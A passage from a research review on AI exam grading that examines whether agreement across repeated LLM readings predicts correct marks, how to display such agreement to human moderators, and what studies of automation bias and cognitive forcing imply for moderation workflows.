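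Agreement measures only random error. It can help predict whether a mark is right when random error causes many of the mistakes, or when scripts with a large random error also tend to have a large shared error.

Which causes of error the readings share depends on what the designer varied. If one model is 100 points harsher than the others, all of its readings share that harshness, but it shows up as disagreement when the readings come from several models. Other causes can affect all the models. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, deliberately gave five models false solutions to physics questions, and the models' marks became less accurate. A mistake in a real mark scheme would likewise affect every reading by every model.

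A board can correct a shared error if it is similar across scripts. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that recalibration could correct. In the worst case, recalibration reduced the rate of wrong fails at a cut-off mark from 56% to 10%. It did not remove a model's disagreements with human markers about particular essays, and those are the errors a moderator has to find.

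### Graders that repeat their mistakes

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on handwritten exams in Arabic and English from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. Claude Code marked 15 papers twice, a week apart. The average totals in the two runs differed by 0.18 marks out of 20, and no paper crossed a grade boundary. But its totals were on average 1.18 marks above the human marker's in the first run and 1.37 above in the second. Averaging the two runs would still leave the totals about 1.3 marks above the human marker's.

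AlGhamdi was the only human marker, so severe marking could explain part of the gap. On 20 other papers the AI grader was 0.68 marks too generous, although AlGhamdi had revised 19 individual marks on those papers after comparing both sets. AlGhamdi made no such revisions on the 15 papers that the AI grader marked twice.

The results for different types of question show both the value and the limits of agreement:

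| Question type | Same mark in both AI runs (15 papers) | Same mark as the human marker (20 other papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 96% | 99% |
| Short written answer | 77% | 65% |
| Analysis | 82% | 62% |
| Evaluation | 83% | 59% |
| Drawing | 33% | 55% |

The AI grader's low consistency on drawings was a useful warning, because it often misread them. On evaluation questions, it repeated its own marks more often than on short written answers but matched the human marker less often, so its consistency gave no warning there. On two analysis questions, it tended to award marks for definitions of technical terms that were correct but did not answer the question, a mistake that can easily recur in every reading.

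*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) reports the same difference between consistency and accuracy in 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their maths answers. Three trained people judged each conversation against two or three criteria, and their majority decision was the reference. The table uses kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

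| Model | Agreement with itself over 7 readings | Agreement with people: 1 reading | Agreement with people: majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The two models whose repeated readings varied most had the highest agreement with people. Going from one reading to seven cost seven times as much and did not significantly improve accuracy. The temperature setting mattered more. GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with people was 0.75 at a temperature of 1, but 0.56 at a temperature of zero, where repeated readings hardly vary. Lowering the temperature to get more impressive counts would have made that AI grader worse.

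A majority vote can increase the number of errors. Suppose a model chooses between two possible marks for an answer and picks the wrong one in 60% of readings. The majority of 11 readings will then be wrong about 75% of the time.

Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, compared single readings with the majority of ten on 18,000 algebra solutions, all written by language models. Taking the majority raised the accuracy of three AI graders by between 0.05 and 1.3 percentage points overall. GPT-4o gained 4 points on one question and lost almost 1 on another. On Question 6 it was right 67% of the time with either method. It passed about 45% of the solutions to that question, while people judged only 17% correct. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano was right on 93% of the same solutions, so the question could be marked accurately. GPT-4o evidently repeated the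 same error across readings, and adding more readings would not remove it.

#### With a mark scheme and an official answer

In Lin's experiment, each of the six graders marked every answer three times. A repeated reading gave exactly the same mark 73% of the time, and averaging the three readings didn't change any of the main results. There is little random error to average out when the mark scheme determines most decisions.

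Repeated readings did expose a few accidents. Lin had the graders mark the official answers as if students had written them, and in 3 of 288 readings they gave zero. In each case, the same grader gave the same answer full marks in its other two readings. A moderator who saw one zero and two full marks would know that something had gone wrong.

Lin then removed parts of the mark scheme for 12 of the questions. Without the criteria and mark levels, the graders agreed with each other as much as before. When Lin also removed the official answer, a measure of their agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.63 and marks rose by about 7% of the total available. Each grader marked these versions only once, so the experiment cannot show whether repeated readings would have helped.

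The most repeatable marks came from six questions, mainly free writing, whose exam boards had published no mark scheme. The graders gave almost every answer to these questions about the same mark, and a grader that always gives 85% will agree with itself perfectly. The answers may have been equally good, but no person marked them, so we can't tell from Lin's data.

Yeadon and colleagues had human marks for 55 scripts of physics essays. Showing the models example essays with their marks brought the average AI mark close to the human average, but also made the range of AI marks narrower than the human range. The models' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. When an AI grader bunches its marks like this, high agreement across repeated readings may only mean that it rarely uses the rest of the scale.

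### How well agreement predicts a correct mark

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement across five readings with two alternatives: the confidence each model reported on a scale from 1 to 10, and the probability it assigned to its "yes" or "no" token. Seven models judged whether answers in three science datasets met a given requirement. Agreement was the share of the five readings that gave the majority answer.

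They tested confidence in two ways. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is right on 70% of the decisions where its confidence is 90%, the gap is 20 points. The *ranking score* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | Self-reported confidence | Agreement over 5 readings | Token probability |
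|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all models (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| Ranking score, large models: long chemistry answers | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Ranking score, large models: short science answers | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Ranking score, large models: short electronics answers | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend self-reported confidence because it had the lowest calibration error. With the large models, token probability was slightly better than self-reported confidence for ranking decisions on two of the three datasets. Agreement came last on all three, even though it needs five readings instead of one. With the small models, every method scored between 0.56 and 0.59.

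The calibration result makes agreement look slightly worse than it is, because it treats "5 of 5" as a claim of 100% confidence. A board could measure how often such marks are right and show that percentage instead. But relabelling would not improve the ranking scores, which are poor for all three methods. Williamson's doubts about self-reported confidence and token probabilities therefore still stand, and agreement did no better in this comparison.

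Agreement did badly mainly because it hardly varied. All five readings matched on 89.5% of decisions, but the models were right only about three quarters of the time. Even if every split vote was wrong, about one in six unanimous votes must also have been wrong.

These were yes-or-no decisions by models that anyone can download, the largest with 120 billion parameters. A longer scale leaves more room for readings to differ. The benchmark by Li and colleagues covers 14 questions with scales up to 0–3 or 0–4, and 14 models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, again with five readings. It ranks 14 measures of uncertainty by how well they separate right marks from wrong ones. Entropy had the best average rank (4.7), just ahead of the majority share (4.8), so a board loses little by showing moderators a simple count instead of a more elaborate measure. But the ranks only compare the measures with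 each other, and even the best may be poor at separating right marks from wrong ones.

Li and colleagues also tested measures that compare the wording of the reasons in each reading. These did worse than the count on average, but better for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, on the two public datasets, possibly because its reasons were better. One reading of the physics answer might deduct a mark for the unit and another might deduct one for the equation. Both give 3, so they count as agreeing, but their reasons differ, so at least one reading is mistaken.

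#### When the most consistent model is no more accurate

Ding's main study is much larger, but it tested models on answering questions rather than marking answers. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. The questions were graduate-level multiple-choice science and competition mathematics. Correlations between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement helped to predict correctness in every case, but not strongly.

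The link between agreement and correctness was weakest for the full GPT-4.1, which was the most consistent model on the science questions. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often (62%) and was wrong less often when it did (36%). The 48% figure doesn't indicate the error rate of a current AI grader, because GPT-4.1 is old and the questions were chosen to be hard. The more relevant finding is that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and its agreement then separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Ding found the same pattern in a small check on Claude models, where the most consistent model was less accurate than the second most consistent.

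Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study why wrong answers agree so strongly. For each question, they estimated from the other runs how often the model chose each wrong answer, then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities in multiple-choice science, and 59% to 78% in mathematics. In a new experiment with five downloadable models, it reproduced nearly all of it.

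A stable preference for one wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most wrong majorities. Readings can be fully independent and still agree on a wrong answer, just as two people with the same faulty textbook can make the same mistake without conferring. The wrong majorities this leaves unexplained for GPT-4.1 may be partly due to Ding's participants writing their own prompts.

### When agreement is informative

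The count is most useful where random error is common, as with drawings that the AI grader struggles to read, or answers on the border between two marks. It can also expose accidents such as Lin's stray zeros. It is nearly constant for yes-or-no marking points, at low temperatures, and where an official answer leaves little to decide. In those conditions, moderators will see "5 of 5" beside most marks, including most of the wrong ones.

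A board can find out which situation it is in by running the AI grader several times on scripts with reference marks and counting the errors at each level of agreement. Suppose the results for 1,000 answers are these (the numbers are invented):

| Readings that agree | Answers | Wrong marks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 900 | 72 | 8% |
| 4 of 5 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 40 | 18 | 45% |

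Overall, 10.8% of the marks are wrong. The error rate rises to 45% when only 3 of 5 readings agree, but falls only to 8% when all 5 agree, and those unanimous marks contain two thirds of all the errors. With this AI grader, low agreement is a good reason to check an answer more closely, but moderators have little reason to check less when agreement is high.

The board should repeat the exercise for each type of question and whenever the model, prompt or temperature changes. It may also find that it needs fewer readings than it planned. Ding simulated a rule that stopped asking once a consensus had formed. The rule used 60% fewer answers with no increase in errors, although the consensus could still be wrong.

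## Showing the agreement to the moderator

Even where low agreement identifies doubtful marks, it helps only if moderators respond to it well. No published experiment appears to have shown graders how many repeated AI readings agreed and then recorded which marks they changed. The closest is the Singapore study, in which teachers saw a "high" or "low" confidence badge that partly reflected whether two readings agreed. Outside marking, researchers have tested how people react to second opinions and to conflicting AI answers.

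### Forms the display can take

The same kind of information can look very different on the screen:

| Display | Example | What a moderator may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 3/4, 85% | The mark has an 85% chance of being right. |
| Count | 3/4, 17 of 20 readings | Seventeen markers chose 3. |
| List of marks | 3 (17 times), 4 (twice), 2 (once) | If 3 is wrong, the right mark is probably 4. |
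| Range against grade boundaries | 61–65; grade B is 60–69 | The grade is safe. |
| Badge | High confidence | This mark needs no checking. |

Any of these inferences can be wrong. The percentage is the most misleading, because it looks like a probability. In the earlier invented results for 1,000 answers, moderators would see "100%" for unanimous marks, even though 8% of those marks were wrong. A measured figure such as "marks like this are right 92% of the time" is safer.

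A list of the marks takes longer to read than their average but keeps more information. If an essay gets 12 in ten readings and 18 in the other ten, the average is 15, a mark it never got. The list shows the moderator that the readings are split between two views of the essay.

A range is more useful for a whole paper, where a difference of a few marks may matter only near a grade boundary. But a narrow range can still be too high or too low. The two AI runs that AlGhamdi compared agreed closely, but both were too generous by the human marker's standard. A single stray reading can also widen the range. Leaving out the extreme readings would prevent this, but it would also hide accidents such as the zeros that Lin found.

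The badge is the quickest to read but leaves out the most information. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, and the moderator cannot see it. If "high" means 5 of 5 in the invented example, "low" covers both marks that are wrong 30% of the time and marks that are wrong 45% of the time. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a platform for marking handwritten science and maths that labels each AI mark high, medium or low. Instructors can use the label to decide what appears on the screen, for example by hiding the AI's mark when confidence is low. The moderator then has to mark the answer without being influenced by the AI's mark, whereas a warning beside a visible mark does not remove that influence.

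### What a board hopes for, and what could go wrong

A board that displays agreement hopes that low agreement will make moderators look harder and that high agreement will save them effort. The break-even rule shows why this could work. In the invented results, the likelihood ratio that review needs depends heavily on the count:

| Readings that agree | Error rate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
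| 5 of 5 | 8% | 11.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 45% | 1.2 |

Suppose moderators are four times as likely to change a wrong mark as a right one. Their review would then improve the marks with 3 or 4 matching readings but make the unanimous marks worse. Skipping the unanimous marks would raise accuracy and reduce their work by 90%, but it would leave 72 of the 108 errors uncorrected.

A moderator may mistake "5 of 5" for the verdict of five independent markers. If five examiners each judged a yes-or-no marking point correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would be wrong only about once in every thousand times they all agreed. But repeated readings by one model can all share an error, as they often did on the hard science questions that Ding analysed. It may help a little to write "The AI gave this mark in 5 of 5 attempts" rather than "5 AI markers agree",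 which suggests a panel.

### Singapore teachers and the confidence badge

In the Singapore study, each AI mark came with reasons, either step by step or as a summary, and with a badge. The AI grader was a chain of prompts to OpenAI's o3 model, which worked as follows:

1. The model copies the rules that apply to the question from the full marking guidelines.
2. It turns the official solution into a mark scheme with separate steps.
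3. Two "markers" each mark the student's answer, scoring the value, the unit and the format separately.
4. If any of these scores differ, an "arbitrator" chooses one marker's version and cites the step or rule that the other got wrong.
5. A "confidence estimator" reads all of the above, checks whether the earlier stages followed their instructions, and chooses "high" or "low". Its instructions require "low" if any credible doubt remains.

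The two markers are the same model with the same instructions, so they amount to two readings by one marker. In a development test, adding the second marker raised accuracy by 2.7% and a third raised it by another 1.2%, but accuracy fell with more than three.

Comparing separate scores reveals disagreements that comparing total marks would miss. Uma and colleagues watched two teachers agree on a mark only by coincidence. Each took one mark off the same answer, but the first did so for a missing unit and the second for both the unit and the presentation. When another student got the unit right but the presentation wrong, the first teacher gave full marks, which a senior teacher ruled incorrect.

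The badge resembles a model's own written estimate of its reliability, made with information about whether two readings agreed. It still doesn't measure agreement, because the estimator can choose "high" when the markers disagree, if it rates the arbitrator's decision as convincing, or "low" when they agree. Uma and colleagues acknowledge that the arbitrator also gives little protection when both markers start from the same mistaken premise.

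#### What the teachers did

The 14 teachers had an average of 12 years' experience. The researchers told them how accurate the AI grader was on questions worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 marks, and gave them eight practice questions. The teachers then worked through 32 questions in two 15-minute blocks, with step-by-step reasons in one block and summaries in the other.

For each answer, a teacher could either mark it without seeing the AI's mark, or open the AI's mark, reasons and badge and then keep or change that mark.

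| Reasons | Badge | AI marks accepted | Wrong marks changed (sensitivity) | Right marks kept (specificity) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 84% | 57% | 95% | 12.1 |
| Step by step | Low | 48% | 62% | 86% | 4.6 |
| Summary | High | 73% | 64% | 87% | 5.0 |
| Summary | Low | 38% | 69% | 64% | 1.9 |

The acceptance rates cover all answers, including those that teachers marked themselves. The last three columns cover only the AI marks that teachers opened. These figures come from the article's tables. The article's text swaps the 87% and the 64%, but the published likelihood ratios fit only the table.

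When teachers saw step-by-step reasons and a high-agreement badge, they changed only 57% of the wrong marks they opened, the lowest share of the four combinations. They also changed the fewest right marks, so a change was a good sign that the original mark was wrong. This combination looks the most reassuring on screen, and a moderator in a hurry would be most inclined to trust it.

When the badge showed low agreement, the catch rate was only 5 percentage points higher, whether teachers saw the steps or the summaries. The false overturn rate rose much more, from 5% to 14% with the steps and from 13% to 36% with the summaries. If these differences are taken at face value, the badge made teachers more willing to change a mark but worse at choosing which marks to change.

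#### How much of the difference the badge caused

Each badge belonged to a particular AI mark and was not assigned at random, so the low-badge answers differed from the others in more than the badge. The article lists 16 questions, apparently one of the two blocks. The AI mark was wrong on two of the 13 questions with a high badge and two of the three with a low badge.

Teachers would therefore have accepted fewer of the low-badge marks even if the screen had shown no badge. Suppose both blocks had this mix and teachers opened every AI mark. The rates in the table then imply that, with the step-by-step reasons, teachers kept 87% of the high-badge marks and 54% of the low-badge ones. If the badge had not affected how often they kept right marks or how often they kept wrong ones, they would still have kept only 60% of the low-badge marks. Most of the drop in acceptance would then be due to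 more of the low-badge marks being wrong.

The rates are also based on very few decisions. If the list does describe one block, each teacher saw only one right mark with a low badge for each type of reasons. The false overturn rates of 14% and 36% are then based on at most 14 decisions each, all about 1-mark questions. Keeping 64% of right marks could mean 9 out of 14, or 7 out of 11. The catch rates are based on at most 28 decisions each.

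Uma and colleagues recommend showing the steps by default when the badge is high and a summary when it is low, with the steps one click away. Showing the steps with a high badge has some merit. With 2 wrong marks in 13, review of high-badge marks needs a likelihood ratio of 5.5, which the teachers reached with the steps and narrowly missed with the summaries. But the steps also led teachers to miss the most errors, and this default pairs them with the high badge.

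They also suggest an "are you sure?" prompt when a teacher overturns a high-badge mark. That seems unwise with step-by-step reasons, since those overturns were the study's most reliable sign of an error. The prompt might discourage some of the few corrections teachers still make when the badge is high.

#### What the teachers said

In interviews, teachers said they first judged how much work an answer would take to mark. If it looked easy, they accepted the AI's mark when the badge was high and marked it themselves when the badge was low, because that was quicker than reading the explanation. When a student's working differed from the official solution, some preferred to mark it themselves whatever the badge, because they expected the AI to do little more than compare the two.

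They disagreed about how useful the badge was. One took "low" as a warning that the AI had made a mistake. Another asked why anyone should trust the confidence of a system whose marks were sometimes wrong.

The teachers' comments also suggest why they missed errors when shown the step-by-step reasons. A teacher who saw that the AI grader had the correct rubric and guideline could assume that its mark was correct too, although the grader can still apply the right rule wrongly. The summaries sometimes left teachers unsure why the AI had given a mark, so they went back to the student's working. That may be why they changed more marks when shown the summaries, including some that were already correct.

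Teachers also valued the steps because the steps let them show a parent exactly where a mark came from. They found a summary sufficient for familiar questions but wanted the steps for new ones. On 3- and 4-mark questions, opening and then overturning the AI's mark took 15 to 20 seconds longer with a summary than with the steps. Overall workload ratings were about 3.3 out of 10 for both.

All 14 teachers were salaried employees of Geniebook, the education company that funded the research, and so were two of the three researchers. The company had no veto over publication, and the researchers assured the teachers that their answers would not affect their jobs. Even so, the people testing the product were unusually closely connected to it. Every display in the study included a badge, so the study cannot show whether adding reasons or a badge improves on the mark alone.

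### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of disagreement directly. In the first experiment, 428 people recruited online decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They saw an AI's answer beside each review, and the AI was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw the answers of another person, who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

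Second opinions made people follow the AI less often, so they caught more of its errors but also overturned more of its correct answers. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The table shows the chance that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review, calculated from the published regression. The second opinions here come from the people who agreed with the AI most often.

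| | No second opinion | Second opinion agrees | Second opinion disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| AI is wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |

When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, people became much more willing to overturn the AI, but not more selective. The likelihood ratio of an overturn was about 1.6 without a second opinion and 1.4 with one that disagreed. The pattern was the same with the low badge, but in this study the researchers assigned the displays at random.

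Disagreement can still be a useful warning. If it is common where the AI is wrong and rare where the AI is right, people who become readier to overturn the AI when they see disagreement will mostly overturn wrong answers. In this experiment, second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right, and Lu, Wang and Yin think this limited the benefit. A marking display would have the same problem if the AI grader's repeated readings often disagreed when its mark was correct.

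The experiment is somewhat reassuring about showing high agreement, since a second opinion that supported the AI did not make people follow the AI more. When the AI was wrong, they followed it less than people who saw no second opinion. But one person's agreement is much weaker than "20 of 20", and these participants saw plenty of disagreement on other reviews. A moderator who sees "5 of 5" on nine scripts out of ten may react differently.

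A second experiment, with 516 people, described the second opinion as coming either from a person or from another AI model. The stated source made no clear difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them. If moderators react similarly, labelling repeated readings as AI will not be enough to stop them from treating the readings as separate opinions.

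In a third experiment, 336 people did the same task, and some could request a second opinion. Among everyone with this option, over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose. Among those who used it at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who request second opinions may differ from those who do not, so this last result is promising but tentative.

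### Several answers from the same AI

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to repeated readings. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Each passage gave either the right answer, the United Kingdom, or a wrong one, Germany. Passages with the same answer were paraphrases of each other, so three that agreed contained no more evidence than one.

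The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer after starting with a different one. Where three passages conflicted, it counts switches to the majority answer.

| Passages shown | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three, all agreeing | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

Sixteen people first had the right answer and then read two or three passages that agreed on the wrong one. Fifteen of them gave up the right answer. A single passage was already so persuasive that the experiment could hardly detect any extra effect of agreement. When the passages split, about three people in ten resisted the majority, whether it was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but again disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI without helping them tell when they should follow it.

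Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study counted the passages as votes. One felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Conflicting passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI. People who read two passages answered questions about the content better when the passages conflicted, but conflict had no significant effect among those who read three. More readings on the screen may therefore be harder to use, even if they give a better estimate of agreement.

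The participants were members of the public answering one general-knowledge question. An examiner can settle a disagreement better by checking the student's work against the mark scheme than by counting how many readings agree.

### Contradictions that people can check

People may respond better when they can see what the disagreement is about. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 US adults answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Some of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put Brazil's share at about half.

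People accepted 83% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 70% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So the contradiction removed the harm the explanation would otherwise have done, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. These contradictions had arisen naturally, so the questions involved may have been easier to get right. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers people would have rejected because of one. Such rejections were the main harm from disagreement in the other studies.

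Kim and colleagues got a more balanced result by adding links to sources. When answers came without explanations, the links raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

A screen for moderators could combine these ideas by showing where the readings differ and linking to that part of the student's work. For the physics answer, it might read:

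- Unit: withheld in 18 of 20 readings (see last line)
- Substitution: withheld in 1 of 20 readings (see line 2)
- Equation and value: given in all 20 readings

Unlike a bare count, this shows the moderator where to look. It would also reveal when readings reach the same total for different reasons.

More detail is not necessarily better, though. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared showing uncertainty for tokens, for relations within an AI's answer, and for the whole answer. Showing it for tokens made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI. The researchers warn that fine detail can increase acceptance without helping people detect errors. A moderator might likewise study the counts for each marking point without opening the script.

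Nobody appears to have tested a display like this on graders. It would also show no disagreement for the faint "m", because every reading would withhold the unit mark.

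## Choosing when moderators see the output, and on which work

Most of the displays so far showed the AI's mark before the moderator had formed a view of the answer. A designer can instead hold the mark back until the moderator has given their own, or show it only on some scripts. If software uses the readings only to decide which scripts need a person, the moderator may never see the mark.

### Four possible orders

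| Order | What it protects against | Time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mark first | Slips the moderator would make alone, where the AI is right | Least, because the moderator can accept without marking | The moderator anchors on the mark or accepts it unread |
| Own mark first, then the AI's | Anchoring in the first mark | A full marking plus a comparison | The first mark is careless, or the moderator gives way to a wrong AI mark |
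| AI mark on request | Anchoring, on scripts where the moderator doesn't ask | Depends on how often the moderator asks | The moderator asks every time, or mainly on answers the AI also finds hard |
| AI mark only where the two marks differ | Anchoring, and time spent reading marks that match | A full marking plus a decision on each difference | Errors that the moderator and the AI share never come up |

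In the physics answer, the student wrote "80 m" but the transcription lost the "m". A moderator who has to mark the answer before seeing the AI grader's mark reads the last line, gives 4, and then finds that the AI grader gave 3. The difference gives the moderator a reason to look at the unit again. A moderator who sees the 3 first has to notice the faint "m" without that prompt.

### Committing to a mark first

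Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove:

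| | No AI | AI at once | AI after forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's errors, though they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, so forcing probably also led people to reject some good advice. The three methods did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first answer over imposing a short delay.

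Participants rated the forced versions as slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) but no more difficult. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can add to mental load and lower performance.

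#### Experts who kept their first answer

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested professionals on their own kind of work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Because each decision was yes or no, the published accuracy figures convert into the measures used for moderators. These are for the findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree:

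| | AI first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 62% | 66% |
| False overturn rate | 4% | 6% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 15 | about 11 |
| Median time per X-ray (all findings) | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

Radiologists who committed to a reading first disagreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The groups were small and the differences could be due to chance, so the likelihood ratios do not show that either order is better.

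The clearer result is that the second group rarely changed its mind. Its members revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and the radiologists on about 90%, so they would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often. An exam board that asks moderators for their own mark first may likewise pay for AI output that they hardly use.

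Fogliato and colleagues were surprised that radiologists took no significant extra time when they committed to their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. This may not carry over to moderation, because a radiologist has to study the X-ray in either order, whereas a moderator who sees "3/4" first can accept it after a glance.

#### People who gave way

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their first experiment, 150 members of the public read witness statements and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictional AI was wrong about one case in three. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other saw the assessment first. For the case that the AI got wrong, the shares of people with the right answer were:

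| | AI first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement, with no AI on the screen | 37% | 66% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 34% | 43% |

People who judged first made much better initial judgements, but most of that advantage then disappeared. The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant, and a second experiment with 260 people again found no lasting benefit. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's answer, but another 32 chose "medium", so counting only accepted errors would have missed much of the harm.

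Revising an answer after seeing AI advice can improve accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 participants answered first and then saw an AI's advice, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 73%. Four of the five AIs were each right 66% of the time, but participants' final accuracy with them ranged from 67% to 78%. It was higher when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. No group saw the advice before answering, so the experiment cannot show how the order affected accuracy.

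The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, which may be why they kept their diagnoses when other participants deferred. Examiners could behave like either group. A board can protect itself against both behaviours by keeping the first mark on record and sending any large difference to someone else. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process in which a person decides first, an AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles discrepancies.

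The software should make that referral automatically. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy did not restore this willingness to the level seen without AI. Committing to a judgement first does not solve the problem either, since the radiologists who did so were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

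### Careless first marks, and marks on request

A moderator who has to enter a mark before seeing the AI's can type "3" without reading the answer. On a 4-mark question, that guess takes a second and will often be right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos dropped 49 of their 260 participants who, in more than half of their answers, had named an ingredient that was not on the plate. Those participants were online workers with little at stake, but moderators paid per script would also have a reason to rush.

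A careless first mark is worse than none, because it leads the board to believe it has an independent judgement. Suppose the moderator types 2 without reading the answer, sees the AI's 3 and switches to 3. Nobody has checked the answer, but the record shows a moderator who made a mistake and learned from the AI, with a weight of advice of 1.

Some safeguards are easy to add. Moderators can enter a decision on each marking point instead of a total. The first mark can stand unless a second person approves a change. The system can also withhold the AI's mark on a random share of scripts, so that moderators never know whether they will see one. None of the experiments above tested these safeguards, all of which slow moderation.

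Showing the mark on request lets moderators choose when to see it. A confident examiner can work through easy answers alone and ask only when in doubt. But people and AI can struggle with the same answers, as the trained tutors and GPT-4 did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Moderators who ask for help with hard answers may therefore see the AI's mark where it is least reliable. If they ask on every script, the design is effectively the same as showing the AI's mark first.

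### Showing the AI's mark only where it differs

In this design, the moderator marks the work unaided, software compares that mark with the AI's, and the moderator sees the AI's mark only if the two differ. This gives the moderator less to read, but it cannot reveal an error that both the moderator and the AI have made.

The tutors' results show how much that can matter. The AI was wrong on 20 of 100 responses. Working alone, the tutors would also be wrong on about 10 of those, and with a yes-or-no label their wrong answers would always match the AI's. They would be wrong on about 20 of the other 80 as well. The software would therefore show about 30 differences, about 10 where the AI was wrong and 20 where the tutors were. Even if someone settled all of them correctly, about 10 of the AI's errors would remain, and the software would not flag them. Longer mark scales reveal more of these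 shared errors, because two wrong marks can differ.

Essay marking needs a tolerance, since two competent markers often differ by a mark or two. A narrow tolerance sends too much work to review, as Vidal Rodeiro's 10% limit did for GCSE English when the first mark was hidden.

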